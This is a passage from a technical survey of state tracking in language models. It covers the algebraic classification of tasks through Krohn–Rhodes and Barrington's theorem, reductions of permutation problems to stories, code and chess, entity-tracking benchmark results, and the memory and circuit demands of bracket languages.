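The untrained networks did about as well as the trained ones because their vectors still carry information about recent symbols, and in these processes recent symbols nearly determine the belief. Shuffling the beliefs, a test that *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) also uses, shows that the probe can't fit arbitrary targets, but not that the network learned the belief during training. In Shai and colleagues' experiment, the fractal emerged gradually, which is stronger evidence of learning.

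### What a proof of representation would have to assume

Shai and colleagues hypothesised that transformers that minimise next-token loss must represent the probabilities of the entire future. They cited a theorem for recurrent networks, but called its implication for transformers "much less obvious". *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) overstates their claim by crediting them with having shown this for transformers.

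A recurrent network that always predicts correctly must have different hidden vectors after pasts from different causal states, so its hidden vector determines the causal state. This follows from the argument behind the memory bound.

This argument fails for a transformer because later positions can also attend to the earlier tokens. It works if we assume that the vector at one position and the next symbol together determine the vector at the next position. If each vector also determines the correct probabilities for the next symbol, it determines the probabilities of every longer future, one step at a time. Pasts from different causal states must then have different vectors. Ordinary next-token training does not penalise violations of this assumption, but *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains transformers to meet it by adding a small network that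 predicts the next vector and penalising that network's errors.

Even with this assumption, the proof shows only that some function can recover the state from the vector. Proving that the function is linear would require a further assumption about the solutions that training finds.

The proof also requires perfect predictions, but experiments can only show that a network's predictions are close to perfect. X stopped training when the loss was within 0.02 nats (0.029 bits) per symbol of the optimum. A predictor that sees only the last ten symbols of the Even Process would pass that test without tracking the state, because its loss is only 0.0079 bits per symbol above the optimum.

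## Classifying a task by the algebra of its updates

Merrill and colleagues compared three tasks that each have 60 states and therefore need the same amount of memory. In Z60, the state is the position of a dial with 60 positions, and each update turns the dial by some amount. In A4 × Z5, the state is the position of a five-position dial together with the order of four cups, and each update turns the dial and makes an even number of swaps among the cups. In A5, the state is the order of five cups, and each update makes an even number of swaps. TC0 circuits can solve Z60 and A4 × Z5 at every length, but they can solve A5 at every length only if TC0 equals NC1.

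A task's difficulty depends on how its updates combine, so the number of states is a poor guide to it. Composing the updates in every possible order gives the task's monoid, which can be much larger than its set of states. For example, tracking one ball among five cups as the cups are shuffled requires only five states, but the monoid is S5, which has 120 elements.

### The Krohn–Rhodes theorem

In 1965, Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that a cascade of just two types of elementary machine can simulate any finite semiautomaton. One type is a resettable memory, which holds one of two values and at each step either stores a new value or keeps the old one. The other is a *simple group*, a group that doesn't break down into smaller groups. The commutative simple groups are counters modulo a prime number, and A5 is the smallest non-commutative one.

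In a cascade, the first machine reads only the input. Each later machine reads only the input and the current states of the machines before it. For example, a cascade of two machines can track a light with two buttons, one that flips it and one that turns it off. The first machine is a counter that counts the flips modulo 2 and ignores the off button. The second is a memory that stores the counter's value whenever someone presses "off". If the light starts off and both machines start at 0, the light is on exactly when the counter and the memory differ. After the presses flip, off, flip, flip, flip, the memory holds 1 and the counter holds 0, so the light is on.

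A cascade is formally called a *wreath product*. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* states the theorem that every finite monoid M *divides* a wreath product of resettable memories and simple groups. This means one can obtain M by taking part of the cascade and treating some of its elements as equal. The simple groups in the cascade must also divide M, so a monoid that contains no groups needs only memories.

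Simple groups are also irreducible, meaning that a simple group that divides a cascade of two machines already divides one of them. Therefore, no number of counters and memories can simulate A5. Irreducibility makes it possible to classify tasks by the parts they need, even though the same monoid may have several decompositions. Liu and colleagues compare the theorem to prime factorisation, which guarantees that factors exist without giving a way to find them. They also note that the number of stages depends on the number of states, not the length of the input.

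### Four levels of state tracking

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* divides tasks into four levels by the parts they need. Each level in this table includes all the levels above it.

| Level | Example in code | Parts needed | Class of the word problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write once (r-trivial) | `let x = 4` | Bits that can change only once | AC0 |
| Overwrite by value (aperiodic) | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | Resettable memories | AC0 |
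| Update from the variable's own value (solvable) | `x = x + 5` | Memories and counters modulo primes | TC0 |
| Swap variables (general) | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | Memories and any simple groups | NC1 |

The formal definitions concern the monoid rather than the code. Let xM be the set of all updates that can result from performing x and then any further updates. A monoid is *r-trivial* if xM = yM only when x = y. This means that two different updates can never each lead to the other, so no later update can undo a change. A variable that accepts only its first value behaves this way. A variable that can be overwritten doesn't, because `x = 4` can follow `x = 2` and `x = 2` can follow `x = 4`.

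A monoid is *aperiodic* if for every update u there is some n such that uⁿ = uⁿ⁺¹. For an assignment such as `x = 4`, n is 1, because repeating the assignment has no further effect. A constant-depth circuit can find the current value by testing in parallel whether each position holds an assignment and no later position does. An OR gate for each possible value then combines the results.

The update `x = x + 5` is not aperiodic if x wraps around after 9, because performing it twice restores the original value, so repeating it alternates between two effects forever. If x could grow without limit, the task would have infinitely many states and the theorem would not apply. The monoid is *solvable* ("soluble" in some papers) if every group inside it is solvable. The general level requires only that the monoid be finite.

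### Testing for solvability with commutators

The *commutator* of two updates a and b is aba⁻¹b⁻¹, which means perform a, perform b, undo a, then undo b. In this section, the leftmost update in a product happens first. If the order of a and b doesn't matter, the updates cancel and the commutator leaves the state unchanged.

A group's *commutator subgroup* consists of its commutators and everything that can be composed from them. *Bounded Width Branching Programs* (Barrington, 1986) defines a group as solvable if repeatedly taking the commutator subgroup eventually leaves only the do-nothing update. Otherwise, the process reaches a larger group that is its own commutator subgroup, and shrinks no further.

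Undoing a permutation takes as many swaps as making it, so every commutator can be made with an even number of swaps. With three cups, the only even permutations are the do-nothing update and the two rotations that move every cup. These commute, so the next round of commutators produces only the do-nothing update, which makes S3 solvable.

This structure also gives a way to track three cups by counting. Let r be the rotation that sends place 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and let x be the swap of places 1 and 2. Every permutation has the form rᶜxᵇ, where c is 0, 1 or 2 and b is 0 or 1. The three swaps are:

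- places 1 and 2: x
- places 2 and 3: rx
- places 1 and 3: r²x

Moving a rotation in front of x reverses its direction, because xr = r⁻¹x. One can therefore move all the rotations to the front of the product and add them modulo 3. A rotation counts as positive if an even number of x's came before it and negative if an odd number did. The remaining x's cancel in pairs, so only their parity matters.

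Suppose the swaps are 1–2, 2–3, 1–3 and 1–2. Their values of c are 0, 1, 2 and 0, and the signs alternate because each swap contains one x. The total is 0 − 1 + 2 − 0 = 1, and the four x's cancel, so the sequence amounts to r. A ball that starts at place 1 should end at place 2. Following the ball through each swap gives places 2, 3, 1 and 2, which confirms the result. The calculation uses only a parity and a signed count modulo 3, which a constant-depth circuit with counting gates can compute for a list of any length.

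With four cups, the four places can be divided into two pairs in three ways: 12|34, 13|24 and 14|23. Any rearrangement of the places also rearranges these three pairings. Swapping two places exchanges two pairings and leaves the third alone, so an even permutation of the places produces an even permutation of the pairings. Even permutations of three things commute, so a commutator of even permutations of the places leaves all three pairings fixed.

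Only four permutations of the places do this: the do-nothing update and the three double swaps, such as swapping 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. These four commute, so their commutators do nothing. The groups shrink from 24 elements to 12, then 4, then 1, so S4 is solvable.

Barrington proved that the same approach works for every solvable group. Each stage splits every update into a part that a counter can track and a remainder in a smaller group. It then uses the counts to adjust the remainders, as the parity adjusted the signs for three cups, and the next stage repeats the process on the smaller group. The number of stages depends on the group, not on the number of updates, so the circuit's depth stays constant. The word problem for every solvable group is therefore in TC0.

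**Five cups.** With five cups, the commutators never die out. The notation (123) stands for the permutation that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Following each place through the four steps shows that

(123)(345)(321)(543) = (235).

The left side is the commutator of (123) and (345), and the right side is another cycle of three places. Renumbering the places gives any cycle of three places as a commutator of two others. These cycles generate all the even permutations, because any two successive swaps equal a composition of such cycles. The commutator subgroup of A5 is therefore A5 itself, and the process stops shrinking the group at 60 elements. The identity needs all five places, which is why four cups don't have this property. Rows of more than five cups do, because one can rearrange five and leave the rest alone.

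### Barrington's theorem

Barrington used permutations of five objects to evaluate logic circuits. In his construction, a *program* is a list of instructions. Each instruction reads one input bit and selects one of two permutations according to the bit's value. The program's result is the product of the selected permutations in order. The aim is to convert a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates into a program whose result shows the circuit's output. If the circuit outputs true, the result should be a chosen 5-cycle, which is a permutation that moves all five objects in a single cycle. If it outputs false, the result should be the identity permutation e, which moves nothing.

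**Input bits.** One instruction is enough. It selects the 5-cycle if the bit is 1 and e if the bit is 0.

**Changing the 5-cycle.** Suppose a program uses the 5-cycle σ to represent true, but we need another 5-cycle τ. Any two 5-cycles differ only in how the places are numbered, so there is a permutation θ with τ = θσθ⁻¹. We replace every permutation p in the program with θpθ⁻¹, which leaves the program's length unchanged. Each θ⁻¹ cancels the θ that follows it, so the program now yields τ for true and still yields e for false.

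To compute NOT, we multiply both permutations in the last instruction by σ⁻¹. The product is then σσ⁻¹ = e when the original formula is true, and σ⁻¹, which is also a 5-cycle, when it is false. Again the length doesn't change.

**AND.** Let P and Q be programs for two conditions, with a as the 5-cycle for P and b as the one for Q. Run P, run Q, run a version of P that uses a⁻¹, and then run a version of Q that uses b⁻¹. There are four cases:

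| First condition | Second condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False | False | e |
| True | False | aa⁻¹ = e |
| False | True | bb⁻¹ = e |
| True | True | aba⁻¹b⁻¹ |

The result differs from e only when both conditions are true, provided that a and b don't commute. To use the program inside a larger one, we also need the commutator to be a 5-cycle. Barrington chose a = (12345) and b = (13542), for which

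(12345)(13542)(54321)(24531) = (13254).

The table below checks this by following each of the five places.

| Starting place | After (12345) | After (13542) | After (54321) | After (24531) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

**OR.** "A or B" is the same as "not (not A and not B)", so OR needs only the steps for AND and NOT.

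An AND or OR gate requires four programs for the circuits that feed it, and those circuits are at least one level shallower. A circuit of depth d therefore becomes a product of at most 4ᵈ permutations. For example, a tree of AND gates can check whether 16 bits are all 1 with depth 4, which gives at most 256 permutations. NC1 circuits have depth at most c log₂ n for some constant c, so the program's length is at most 4 to the power c log₂ n, which equals n²ᶜ and is polynomial in n. Cai and Lipton (1994), in *Subquadratic Simulations of Balanced Formulae by Branching Programs*, reduced the length for a balanced formula of size s from about s² to about s¹·⁸¹.

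An input to any NC1 problem can be turned into a list of permutations in S5, each chosen by looking up one bit of the input. The product of these permutations gives the answer, so solving the S5 word problem solves the original problem. Since the S5 word problem is itself in NC1, it is NC1-complete.

Barrington extended the proof to every non-solvable group. Such a group contains a nontrivial subgroup that is its own commutator subgroup, and every element of that subgroup is a product of a bounded number of commutators. The program grows by a larger factor at each level of the circuit, but its length is still polynomial. In contrast, he proved that a program over S3 that computes the AND of n bits must have length at least proportional to 2ⁿ if it must output one fixed permutation for true and another for false.

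The theorem refuted a 1983 conjecture that a program with a fixed number of states would need exponential length to decide whether most of its input bits are 1. Barrington explained why the conjecture had seemed plausible by imagining a chimpanzee that knows a fixed vocabulary of symbols but can't count. Given a long enough list of instructions, the chimpanzee can still find out whether most squares on a tape are black, because it follows the instructions back to the same squares many times. A finite automaton that reads the tape only once can't do this, because the majority task has infinitely many Nerode classes.

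### One ball is enough

The proof also shows that following a single ball is as hard as tracking the whole arrangement. Suppose the final program represents true by (13254). A ball that starts at place 1 ends at place 1 if the circuit outputs false and at place 3 if it outputs true, so the ball's final position alone reveals the output. Merrill and colleagues use this version of the problem, which asks only whether the first ball is back in first place, in their proof about chess.

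Restricting the updates to swaps doesn't make the task easier. Every permutation in Barrington's program is even, and any even permutation of five places is a product of exactly four swaps, if we add pairs of identical swaps when fewer than four are needed. A circuit of depth d becomes a list of at most 4 × 4ᵈ swaps. Following one ball through such lists is complete for NC1, even though the task has only five states.

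### Placing a new task

The following steps place a task in the hierarchy:

1. Decide what the predictor must answer and find the Nerode classes. If there are infinitely many, the hierarchy doesn't apply.
2. Write each input symbol as a function from states to states.
3. Check whether the state can ever return to a value it has left. If it can't, the task is at the write-once level.
4. Otherwise, check whether repeating some sequence of updates can make the state cycle through two or more values. If no sequence does, the task is aperiodic.
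5. If there are cycles, find the sets of states that some sequences rearrange without merging any of them. For each set, collect the rearrangements into a group and take commutators repeatedly. If they die out for every set, the task is solvable. If they get stuck for any set, the task needs the general level.

The last step often takes less work because every group with fewer than 60 elements is solvable, and so is every group of rearrangements of four or fewer objects.

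| Task | States | Do all updates commute? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First value written to a variable with 1,000 possible values | 1,001 | No | Write once |
| Last value written to that variable, once it has one | 1,000 | No | Aperiodic |
| Lift with 10 floors that stays put if told to go past either end | 10 | No | Aperiodic |
| Running total modulo 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Yes | Solvable |
| Arrangement of four cups | 24 | No | Solvable |
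| One ball among five cups | 5 | No | General |

The table shows why neither the number of states nor commutativity determines a task's level. If all updates commute, every group in the monoid is solvable, but the groups can also be solvable when updates don't commute, as in the four-cup task. Commuting updates can also be harder to track than non-commuting ones. Flips of a switch commute, but computing their parity is outside AC0, whereas tracking a variable that gets overwritten is in AC0 even though overwrites don't commute.

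The form of the code can also mislead, because tasks that update a variable from its own value can belong to different levels. The lift's next floor depends on its current floor, but its updates never cycle because "up" and "down" both preserve the order of the floors. If any sequence of these moves is repeated, the lift eventually ends each repetition on the same floor. The ball's place is also updated from its own value, but that task belongs to the general level. The update `x = x + 5` is at the solvable level because addition only moves values around a cycle, whereas arbitrary lookup tables on five values can produce any permutation in S5.

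A task that swaps variables isn't necessarily general. At least five objects must be able to change places, so the two- and four-variable swap tasks in StateBench, the benchmark that accompanies the hierarchy, are solvable under the hierarchy's definition. The available swaps matter too. With five cups, swaps of neighbouring cups generate all of S5, but if the only swaps are 1–2 and 3–4, the group has four elements, all of which commute.

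Finally, a word problem allows any update at any position, including one that does nothing, but a task may be more restricted. If every symbol in a text flips the switch, the answer depends only on the text's length. A constant-depth circuit without counting gates can output it, because each circuit handles only one length. The monoid still contains a counter modulo 2, so classifying this task by its algebra alone would overstate its difficulty.

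## Reducing stories, code and chess to permutation problems

A proof that a natural task is as hard as tracking five cups uses a *reduction*, an easily computed translation of every S5 word into an instance of that task. Anyone who could solve the natural task at every length could then solve the S5 word problem by translating the word and reading off the answer. So if TC0 circuits can't solve the S5 word problem, they can't solve the natural task either.

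Translating stories into permutations shows only that the stories are no harder than permutations. For example, one can describe a light switch as two cups that change places, but tracking the switch only requires computing parity, which is in TC0. Barrington's theorem guarantees such a translation for every finite state-tracking task. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) relies on this to justify using permutations as a model system, but it doesn't follow that all those tasks are hard.

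The translation must also be too simple to solve the permutation problem itself. Otherwise, it could compute the product of the permutations and output a one-line story containing the answer, and the reduction would prove nothing. The reductions below avoid this by replacing each permutation with a fixed piece of text that doesn't depend on the other permutations.

### Trading coins and swapping variables

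Merrill and colleagues illustrate the idea with five people who each have a coin. Alice, Bob, Carl, Dan and Emma stand for places 1 to 5. Bob has a quarter and the others have dimes, so the quarter represents the ball at place 2.

Take the word p, q, p, where p is (123), q is (345), and the leftmost permutation happens first. Each of them amounts to two swaps, which gives this dictionary:

| Permutation | Story | Python |
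|---|---|---|
| p = (123) | Alice and Bob trade coins. Alice and Carl trade coins. | `a, b = b, a` then `a, c = c, a` |
| q = (345) | Carl and Dan trade coins. Carl and Emma trade coins. | `c, d = d, c` then `c, e = e, c` |

The word becomes a story of six sentences:

> Alice and Bob trade coins. Alice and Carl trade coins. Carl and Dan trade coins. Carl and Emma trade coins. Alice and Bob trade coins. Alice and Carl trade coins.

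The quarter passes from Bob to Alice, then to Carl, then to Dan, who keeps it. The permutations agree: p sends place 2 to place 3, q sends 3 to 4, and the second p leaves 4 alone. As a program, the same word is:

```
a, b, c, d, e = 0, 1, 0, 0, 0
a, b = b, a
a, c = c, a
c, d = d, c
c, e = e, c
a, b = b, a
a, c = c, a
print(d)
```

Python reads both values on the right before it changes either variable, so each line is a true swap, and the program prints 1.

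A dictionary with 120 short entries translates every S5 word. If we use only the 60 even permutations, which are just as hard to compose, every entry can have exactly four sentences, so a circuit can have each sentence's position in the story fixed in advance.

A program can encode permutations without a swap statement. In StateBench, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* writes each swap as three assignments that copy one variable into another, using a temporary variable: `t = a`, `a = b`, `b = t`. Five variables and a spare are therefore enough to encode S5, as long as the program can copy variables and not just assign constants.

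The stories can also differ in whether their sentences name what moves or what stays put. In the coin story, the sentences name the people, who stay put, but not the coins. In Lee's documents, two people swap rooms, and the sentences name the people, who move, but not the rooms. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) introduces a test of each kind. In HandSwap, which extends an older BIG-bench test of shuffled objects, people exchange what they are holding. In LinearWorld, people standing in a line swap positions.

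In HandSwap, one can follow an apple forwards from one holder to the next. In LinearWorld, "Alice swaps positions with Carl" moves Alice to Carl's position, so one finds Alice by working backwards to her last swap and then tracing where Carl was before it. In both searches, each step depends on the previous one. Changing the style reverses the order in which the permutations compose, but the reversed sequence is still an S5 word.

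The number of people makes a bigger difference. Rezaee and colleagues used three people in their main tests, so the group was S3, which a circuit can track by counting. On LinearWorld questions with two possible answers, GPT-3.5 scored 54% after one swap, while the newer GPT-4o scored at least 96% at every length from one to ten swaps. We can't infer from either result how the models would do on long sequences with five people.

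### Chess moves

Merrill and colleagues also reduced S5 to the task of working out a chess position from a starting board and a list of moves. Each move gives only a source square and a target square, such as a8–a7. They put a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. To exchange the pieces on a8 and c8, Black makes six moves:

a8–a7, c8–c6, a7–c7, c6–a6, c7–c8, a6–a8

Because players must take turns, White moves a piece from a1 to b1 or back again after each black move. After the twelve moves, the two black pieces have changed places and everything else is where it started. Every black move follows a row or column, and a queen can move like a rook, so the same moves are legal whichever two of the five pieces stand on a8 and c8. A reader therefore can't tell where the rook is from the list of moves alone.

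Similar sequences of moves swap any other pair, so each permutation has a fixed sequence of moves. The rook finishes on a8 exactly when the permutations return the first object to first place, so the chess task contains the single-ball version of the problem. Merrill and colleagues say that the starting board could arise in a real game and that all the moves are legal. The repeated positions would lead to a draw, but their version of the task ignores draws.

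This reduction doesn't work in standard chess notation, which gives the type of the piece, with R for a rook and Q for a queen, because one can find the rook from the target square of the last move marked R. Chess in standard notation may still be hard, since the notation usually leaves out the source square and a reader must work out which square a queen has just left. Merrill and colleagues claim only that standard notation may make the task easier.

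### Naming the objects

The same thing happens in the coin story if the sentences name the coin. After "Alice gives the quarter to Dan", Dan has the quarter, whatever happened earlier. The last sentence that mentions the quarter is enough to answer the question, so the task is as easy as tracking an overwritten variable.

This applies to the test that started much of the work on state tracking in language models. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, described seven boxes containing everyday objects, followed by up to twelve operations that put objects into a box, remove them, or move them to another box. The model then had to complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". With 100 possible objects and up to three in a box, the number of states is enormous, but an object's last mention determines where it is, because each operation names its objects and the generator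 allows only operations that are possible at the time. A box therefore contains the objects whose last mention puts them there. For this reason, Merrill and colleagues say that this format is not NC1-complete.

The task becomes much harder in theory when instructions move the contents of one box to another without naming them, a variant Kim and Schuster also tested. If Box 6 is empty, we can swap the contents of Boxes 1 and 2 by moving the contents of Box 1 to Box 6, then those of Box 2 to Box 1, then those of Box 6 to Box 2. Box 6 serves the same purpose as the temporary variable in the program. Five boxes with one object each and one empty box can therefore encode any S5 word, if the list of operations can be arbitrarily long.

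*Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) used this variant for a harder version of the box task. This version has 32 operations, and no move names the contents being moved. Only half of the boxes contain objects, so each object moves more often.

### Early results on the box task

Kim and Schuster designed their test after finding a flaw in earlier evidence. A 2021 study by Belinda Li and colleagues trained a probe to read the contents of seven beakers from a language model's activations, and the probe was right about three quarters of the time. Kim and Schuster found that 62.7% of the beakers were still in their initial state. Many others were empty, which can be inferred from a single instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker". On the 12.4% of cases that required tracking a change, the probe was right 3.1% of the time.

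They therefore reported results by the number of operations that had affected the box in question. They also compared each model with a baseline that picks up to three objects at random from those mentioned in the same clause as the box. Of the models in their first comparison, only GPT-3.5 consistently beat this baseline, and it was still right in more than 25% of cases after seven operations on the box. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial contents.

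The GPT-3.5 models had trained on large amounts of code, so Kim and Schuster suspected that code was responsible for their ability to track entities. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested this by comparing open models with versions trained further on code. The extra code clearly helped DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, but it made little difference to smaller Llama and Gemma models. Extra training on mathematics gave no consistent benefit. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama, was right 64.9% of the time when at least one operation had affected the box.

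These scores are old and are weak evidence about current models, but the errors on unnamed contents are still informative. Kim and Schuster trained T5, a much smaller model, directly on the task, and it became almost perfect on the version with named objects. When they added instructions to move unnamed contents, nearly all its mistakes were on examples that required interpreting those instructions. This fits the theory, but twelve operations are too few to test a limit that concerns arbitrarily long inputs. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, suggest that when objects are named, a model may not need to track the state step by step.

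### Tracking objects in short narratives

The box descriptions read more like a program than a story, and nobody had compared models with people on them. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, August 2026) addressed both problems with short generated stories about someone tidying a room. The stories ranged from one object and one location to four of each, and only the models were tested on the hardest ones.

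The 48 people recruited for the study had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. In half of the test they had to recall where an object was, and in the other half they chose between two options. For the models, the equivalent of the second half was to check whether they gave a correct continuation of the story a higher probability than an incorrect one.

When people had to recall the object's location, their accuracy fell from 87.2% on the simplest stories to 65.0% on the hardest they saw. When they chose between continuations instead, it fell from 89.0% to 76.0%. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference. Among the Pythia models, accuracy at choosing between continuations rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, and Drożdż and Heilbron judged that the models reached human level at about 410 million. OLMo 2 models,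 with 1 to 32 billion parameters, also improved with size, except for the largest. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at every level of difficulty.

Replacing the objects with invented words, or with absurd choices such as a volcano, changed average accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models weren't simply guessing from common associations, such as keys belonging in drawers.

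Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that earlier estimates of the model size and code training needed for entity tracking may reflect the artificial format of the box task. Their test was also easier because the stories contained only a few moves, the question was about one object rather than everything in a box, and guessing between two continuations is right half the time. Both model families had trained on some code, so the study can't show that models learn this skill without code.

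The example stories in the paper also name the object and its destination in every move. In one, a woman puts a bookmark in a bag and then moves the bookmark to a drawer. The last mention of the bookmark's location gives the answer, so these stories are like the named boxes rather than the coin trades. A 410-million-parameter model that matches people on these stories might still fail when the sentences name only who traded with whom.

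### How often the hard cases occur

A reduction proves that hard instances exist among all possible stories, programs or games, but not that they are common. Real stories seldom contain long chains of anonymous swaps. In the chess reduction, encoding 100 even permutations, at four swaps each, takes 4,800 moves in which five pieces do nothing but change places. A network could follow every game that people have played and still fail on this one. Merrill and colleagues limit their claim about games, code and narratives to the worst case.

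Within the permutation problem itself, however, the hard words are not rare. Suppose a network gives the right product for 90% of random S5 words, and we want the product of one particular word g₁, g₂, …, gₙ. Choose random permutations r₁ to rₙ and replace the word with

g₁r₁, r₁⁻¹g₂r₂, r₂⁻¹g₃r₃, …, rₙ₋₁⁻¹gₙrₙ.

Each new symbol is completely random, so the network has a 90% chance of being right about the disguised word. In the product, every rᵢ except the last cancels, so we can recover the original answer by undoing rₙ. Repeating this with fresh random permutations and taking the most common answer makes an error as unlikely as we like. Typical random words are therefore about as hard as the hardest ones. It is still unknown how often natural text resembles any of these words.

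StateBench gives some evidence that the difference between naming and swapping matters in practice. Its generator makes matched pairs of tasks by replacing each swap with assignments of the values the swap would have copied. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did well on the version with assignments, but their accuracy on the version with swaps fell to chance as inputs grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Their accuracy also fell to chance on a version that updates variables by adding a number to them. That task is algebraically solvable, so the NC1-completeness of the swaps can't be the whole explanation.

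The same paper finds signs of such dependence in real code samples but leaves open where it arises in other natural data. Even when a text contains many swaps, predicting it may not require tracking them. For example, a sorting program exchanges list items many times, but we can predict its output by putting the items in order.

In ordinary text, recognising the events can be harder than composing them. A pattern-matching rule and a short program solved all 15 of Lee's room-swap documents, because every line had the same form. Lee also adapted a 4-billion-parameter model to identify the value recorded in each of 500 free-form comments from software issue trackers. It was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 61.0% for a baseline that used only each value's frequency in the same projects.

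## Brackets and counters, which need unbounded memory

Five cups have only 120 possible arrangements, however long the list of swaps. Brackets have no such limit, because a program can open any number of them before closing one, and checking the closing brackets requires knowing which ones are still open.

A *Dyck language* is a set of correctly balanced strings of brackets. Dyck-1 has one type of bracket. Dyck-k has k types, and the most recently opened bracket must close first, so `([])` belongs to Dyck-2 but `([)]` doesn't. The *nesting depth* at any point is the number of brackets still open, and Dyck-(k, D) contains only the strings of Dyck-k whose nesting depth never exceeds D.

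A *counter language* is one that a finite automaton can recognize using a fixed number of counters, which it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Dyck-1 is a counter language, and so is aⁿbⁿ, the set of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's.

### How fast the memory grows

A prefix of i opening brackets and a prefix of j opening brackets belong to different Nerode classes whenever i and j differ, because adding i closing brackets balances the first but not the second. Since i can be any number, Dyck-1 has infinitely many classes. The same argument works for aⁿbⁿ.

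Within the first n symbols, the nesting depth ranges from 0 to n. Strings that already contain an error form one more class, which makes n + 2 classes, or about log₂ n bits. With k types, the order of the open brackets matters too. Each of the kᵐ possible sequences of m open brackets belongs to a different class because each needs a different sequence of closing brackets. The memory must therefore hold at least m log₂ k bits at nesting depth m. For inputs of up to 1,000 symbols, one type of bracket requires about 10 bits and two types require 1,001.

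Therefore, no fixed number of counters can check Dyck-2. If each counter changes by at most one per symbol, it has at most 2n + 1 possible values after n symbols. An automaton with q states and c counters then has at most q(2n + 1)ᶜ configurations. For large enough n, this is fewer than the 2ⁿ sequences it must tell apart. Counters can check only a looser rule, Shuffle-Dyck, which requires each bracket type to balance separately and so allows `([)]`.

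Limiting the nesting depth makes the number of classes finite, though it can still be large. Dyck-(8, 10) has about 1.2 billion classes, so identifying one takes 31 bits. In the hierarchy of state-tracking tasks, these depth-limited languages are aperiodic, like overwriting a variable.

In *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) argue that the depth-limited languages are the better model of human language, where clauses rarely nest more than three deep. They show that a recurrent network can store the open brackets in separate slots, one for each level of nesting. With 100,000 types of bracket and a nesting limit of three, their most compact construction uses 150 hidden numbers, whereas one with a hidden number for each possible state would need about 10²⁰.

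### What the next symbol requires

Suppose a network must predict the set of symbols that can come next in a valid string. In Dyck-1, an opening bracket is always possible, a closing bracket is possible if the nesting depth is above zero, and the string can end if the depth is zero. The correct prediction therefore depends only on whether the depth is zero. With several bracket types, it also depends on the type of the most recent unclosed bracket. If the depth is limited to D, it also depends on whether the depth has reached D. In aⁿbⁿ, once the b's have begun, the next symbol is b until the counts are equal, and then the string must end.

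Dyck-1 therefore has infinitely many states but only two predictions. As in the Random-Random-XOR process, states that share a prediction can lead to different predictions later. For example, `((` and `(((` share a prediction, but after two closing brackets only the first string can end. A network that counts correctly only up to five makes no mistakes until a string nests more than five deep, and even then its mistakes may appear only as the brackets close.

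### Memory and circuit depth are separate demands

A TC0 circuit can check whether brackets are balanced, for any number of bracket types. It first computes the nesting depth after every position by subtracting the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones. It computes all the depths at once, since none of the counts depends on another. For Dyck-1, it then checks that the depth is never negative and ends at zero.

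With several types of bracket, the circuit must also find each closing bracket's partner, which is the last opening bracket that raised the nesting depth to its value just before the closing bracket. The circuit can test every pair of positions in parallel and check that partners have the same type, so the number of stages does not depend on the number of brackets.

Recognizing Dyck-1 does require gates that count. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (2022) shows that Dyck-1 is outside AC0. No AC0 circuit can decide whether a string of n bits has as many 1s as 0s, and this problem reduces to Dyck-1. The reduction replaces each 1 with an opening bracket and each 0 with a closing bracket, then adds n opening brackets in front and n closing brackets behind. The result balances exactly when the numbers of 1s and 0s are equal, so an AC0 circuit for Dyck-1 could also compare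 those numbers.

| Task | Minimum memory, inputs of up to 1,000 symbols | Smallest class known to contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 bit | TC0 |
| Arrangement of five cups | 6.91 bits | NC1 |
| Dyck-1 | 9.97 bits | TC0 |
| Dyck-2 | 1,001 bits | TC0 |

Dyck-2 needs about 145 times as much memory as the five-cup game, yet shallower circuits can solve it. Its nesting depth is a sum, which doesn't depend on the order of the terms, and each opening bracket shows its own type. In the cup game, a swap's effect on the ball depends on where earlier swaps have put it.

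A recurrent network whose hidden vector has a fixed number of bits can track five cups however long the sequence is, but it can't check Dyck-1 at every length. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can check Dyck-1 at every length because it can reread the brackets, but it probably can't track five cups at every length.

Some tasks require both difficult state tracking and unbounded memory. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluating Boolean formulas, along with the S5 word problem, as complete for NC1. Formulas can also contain any number of nested brackets, so evaluating them in one pass requires unbounded memory.

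### Counting in recurrent networks

The *LSTM*, a recurrent network from 1997, controls its memory with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. Each memory cell c follows the rule

c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t c̃_t,

where f_t and i_t are gates and c̃_t is a proposed change between −1 and 1. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, point out that this rule becomes a counter if both gates equal 1 and c̃_t is +1 for an a and −1 for a b. The gates and the change are all at the ends of their ranges, so training can reach these values simply by making the inputs to them large.

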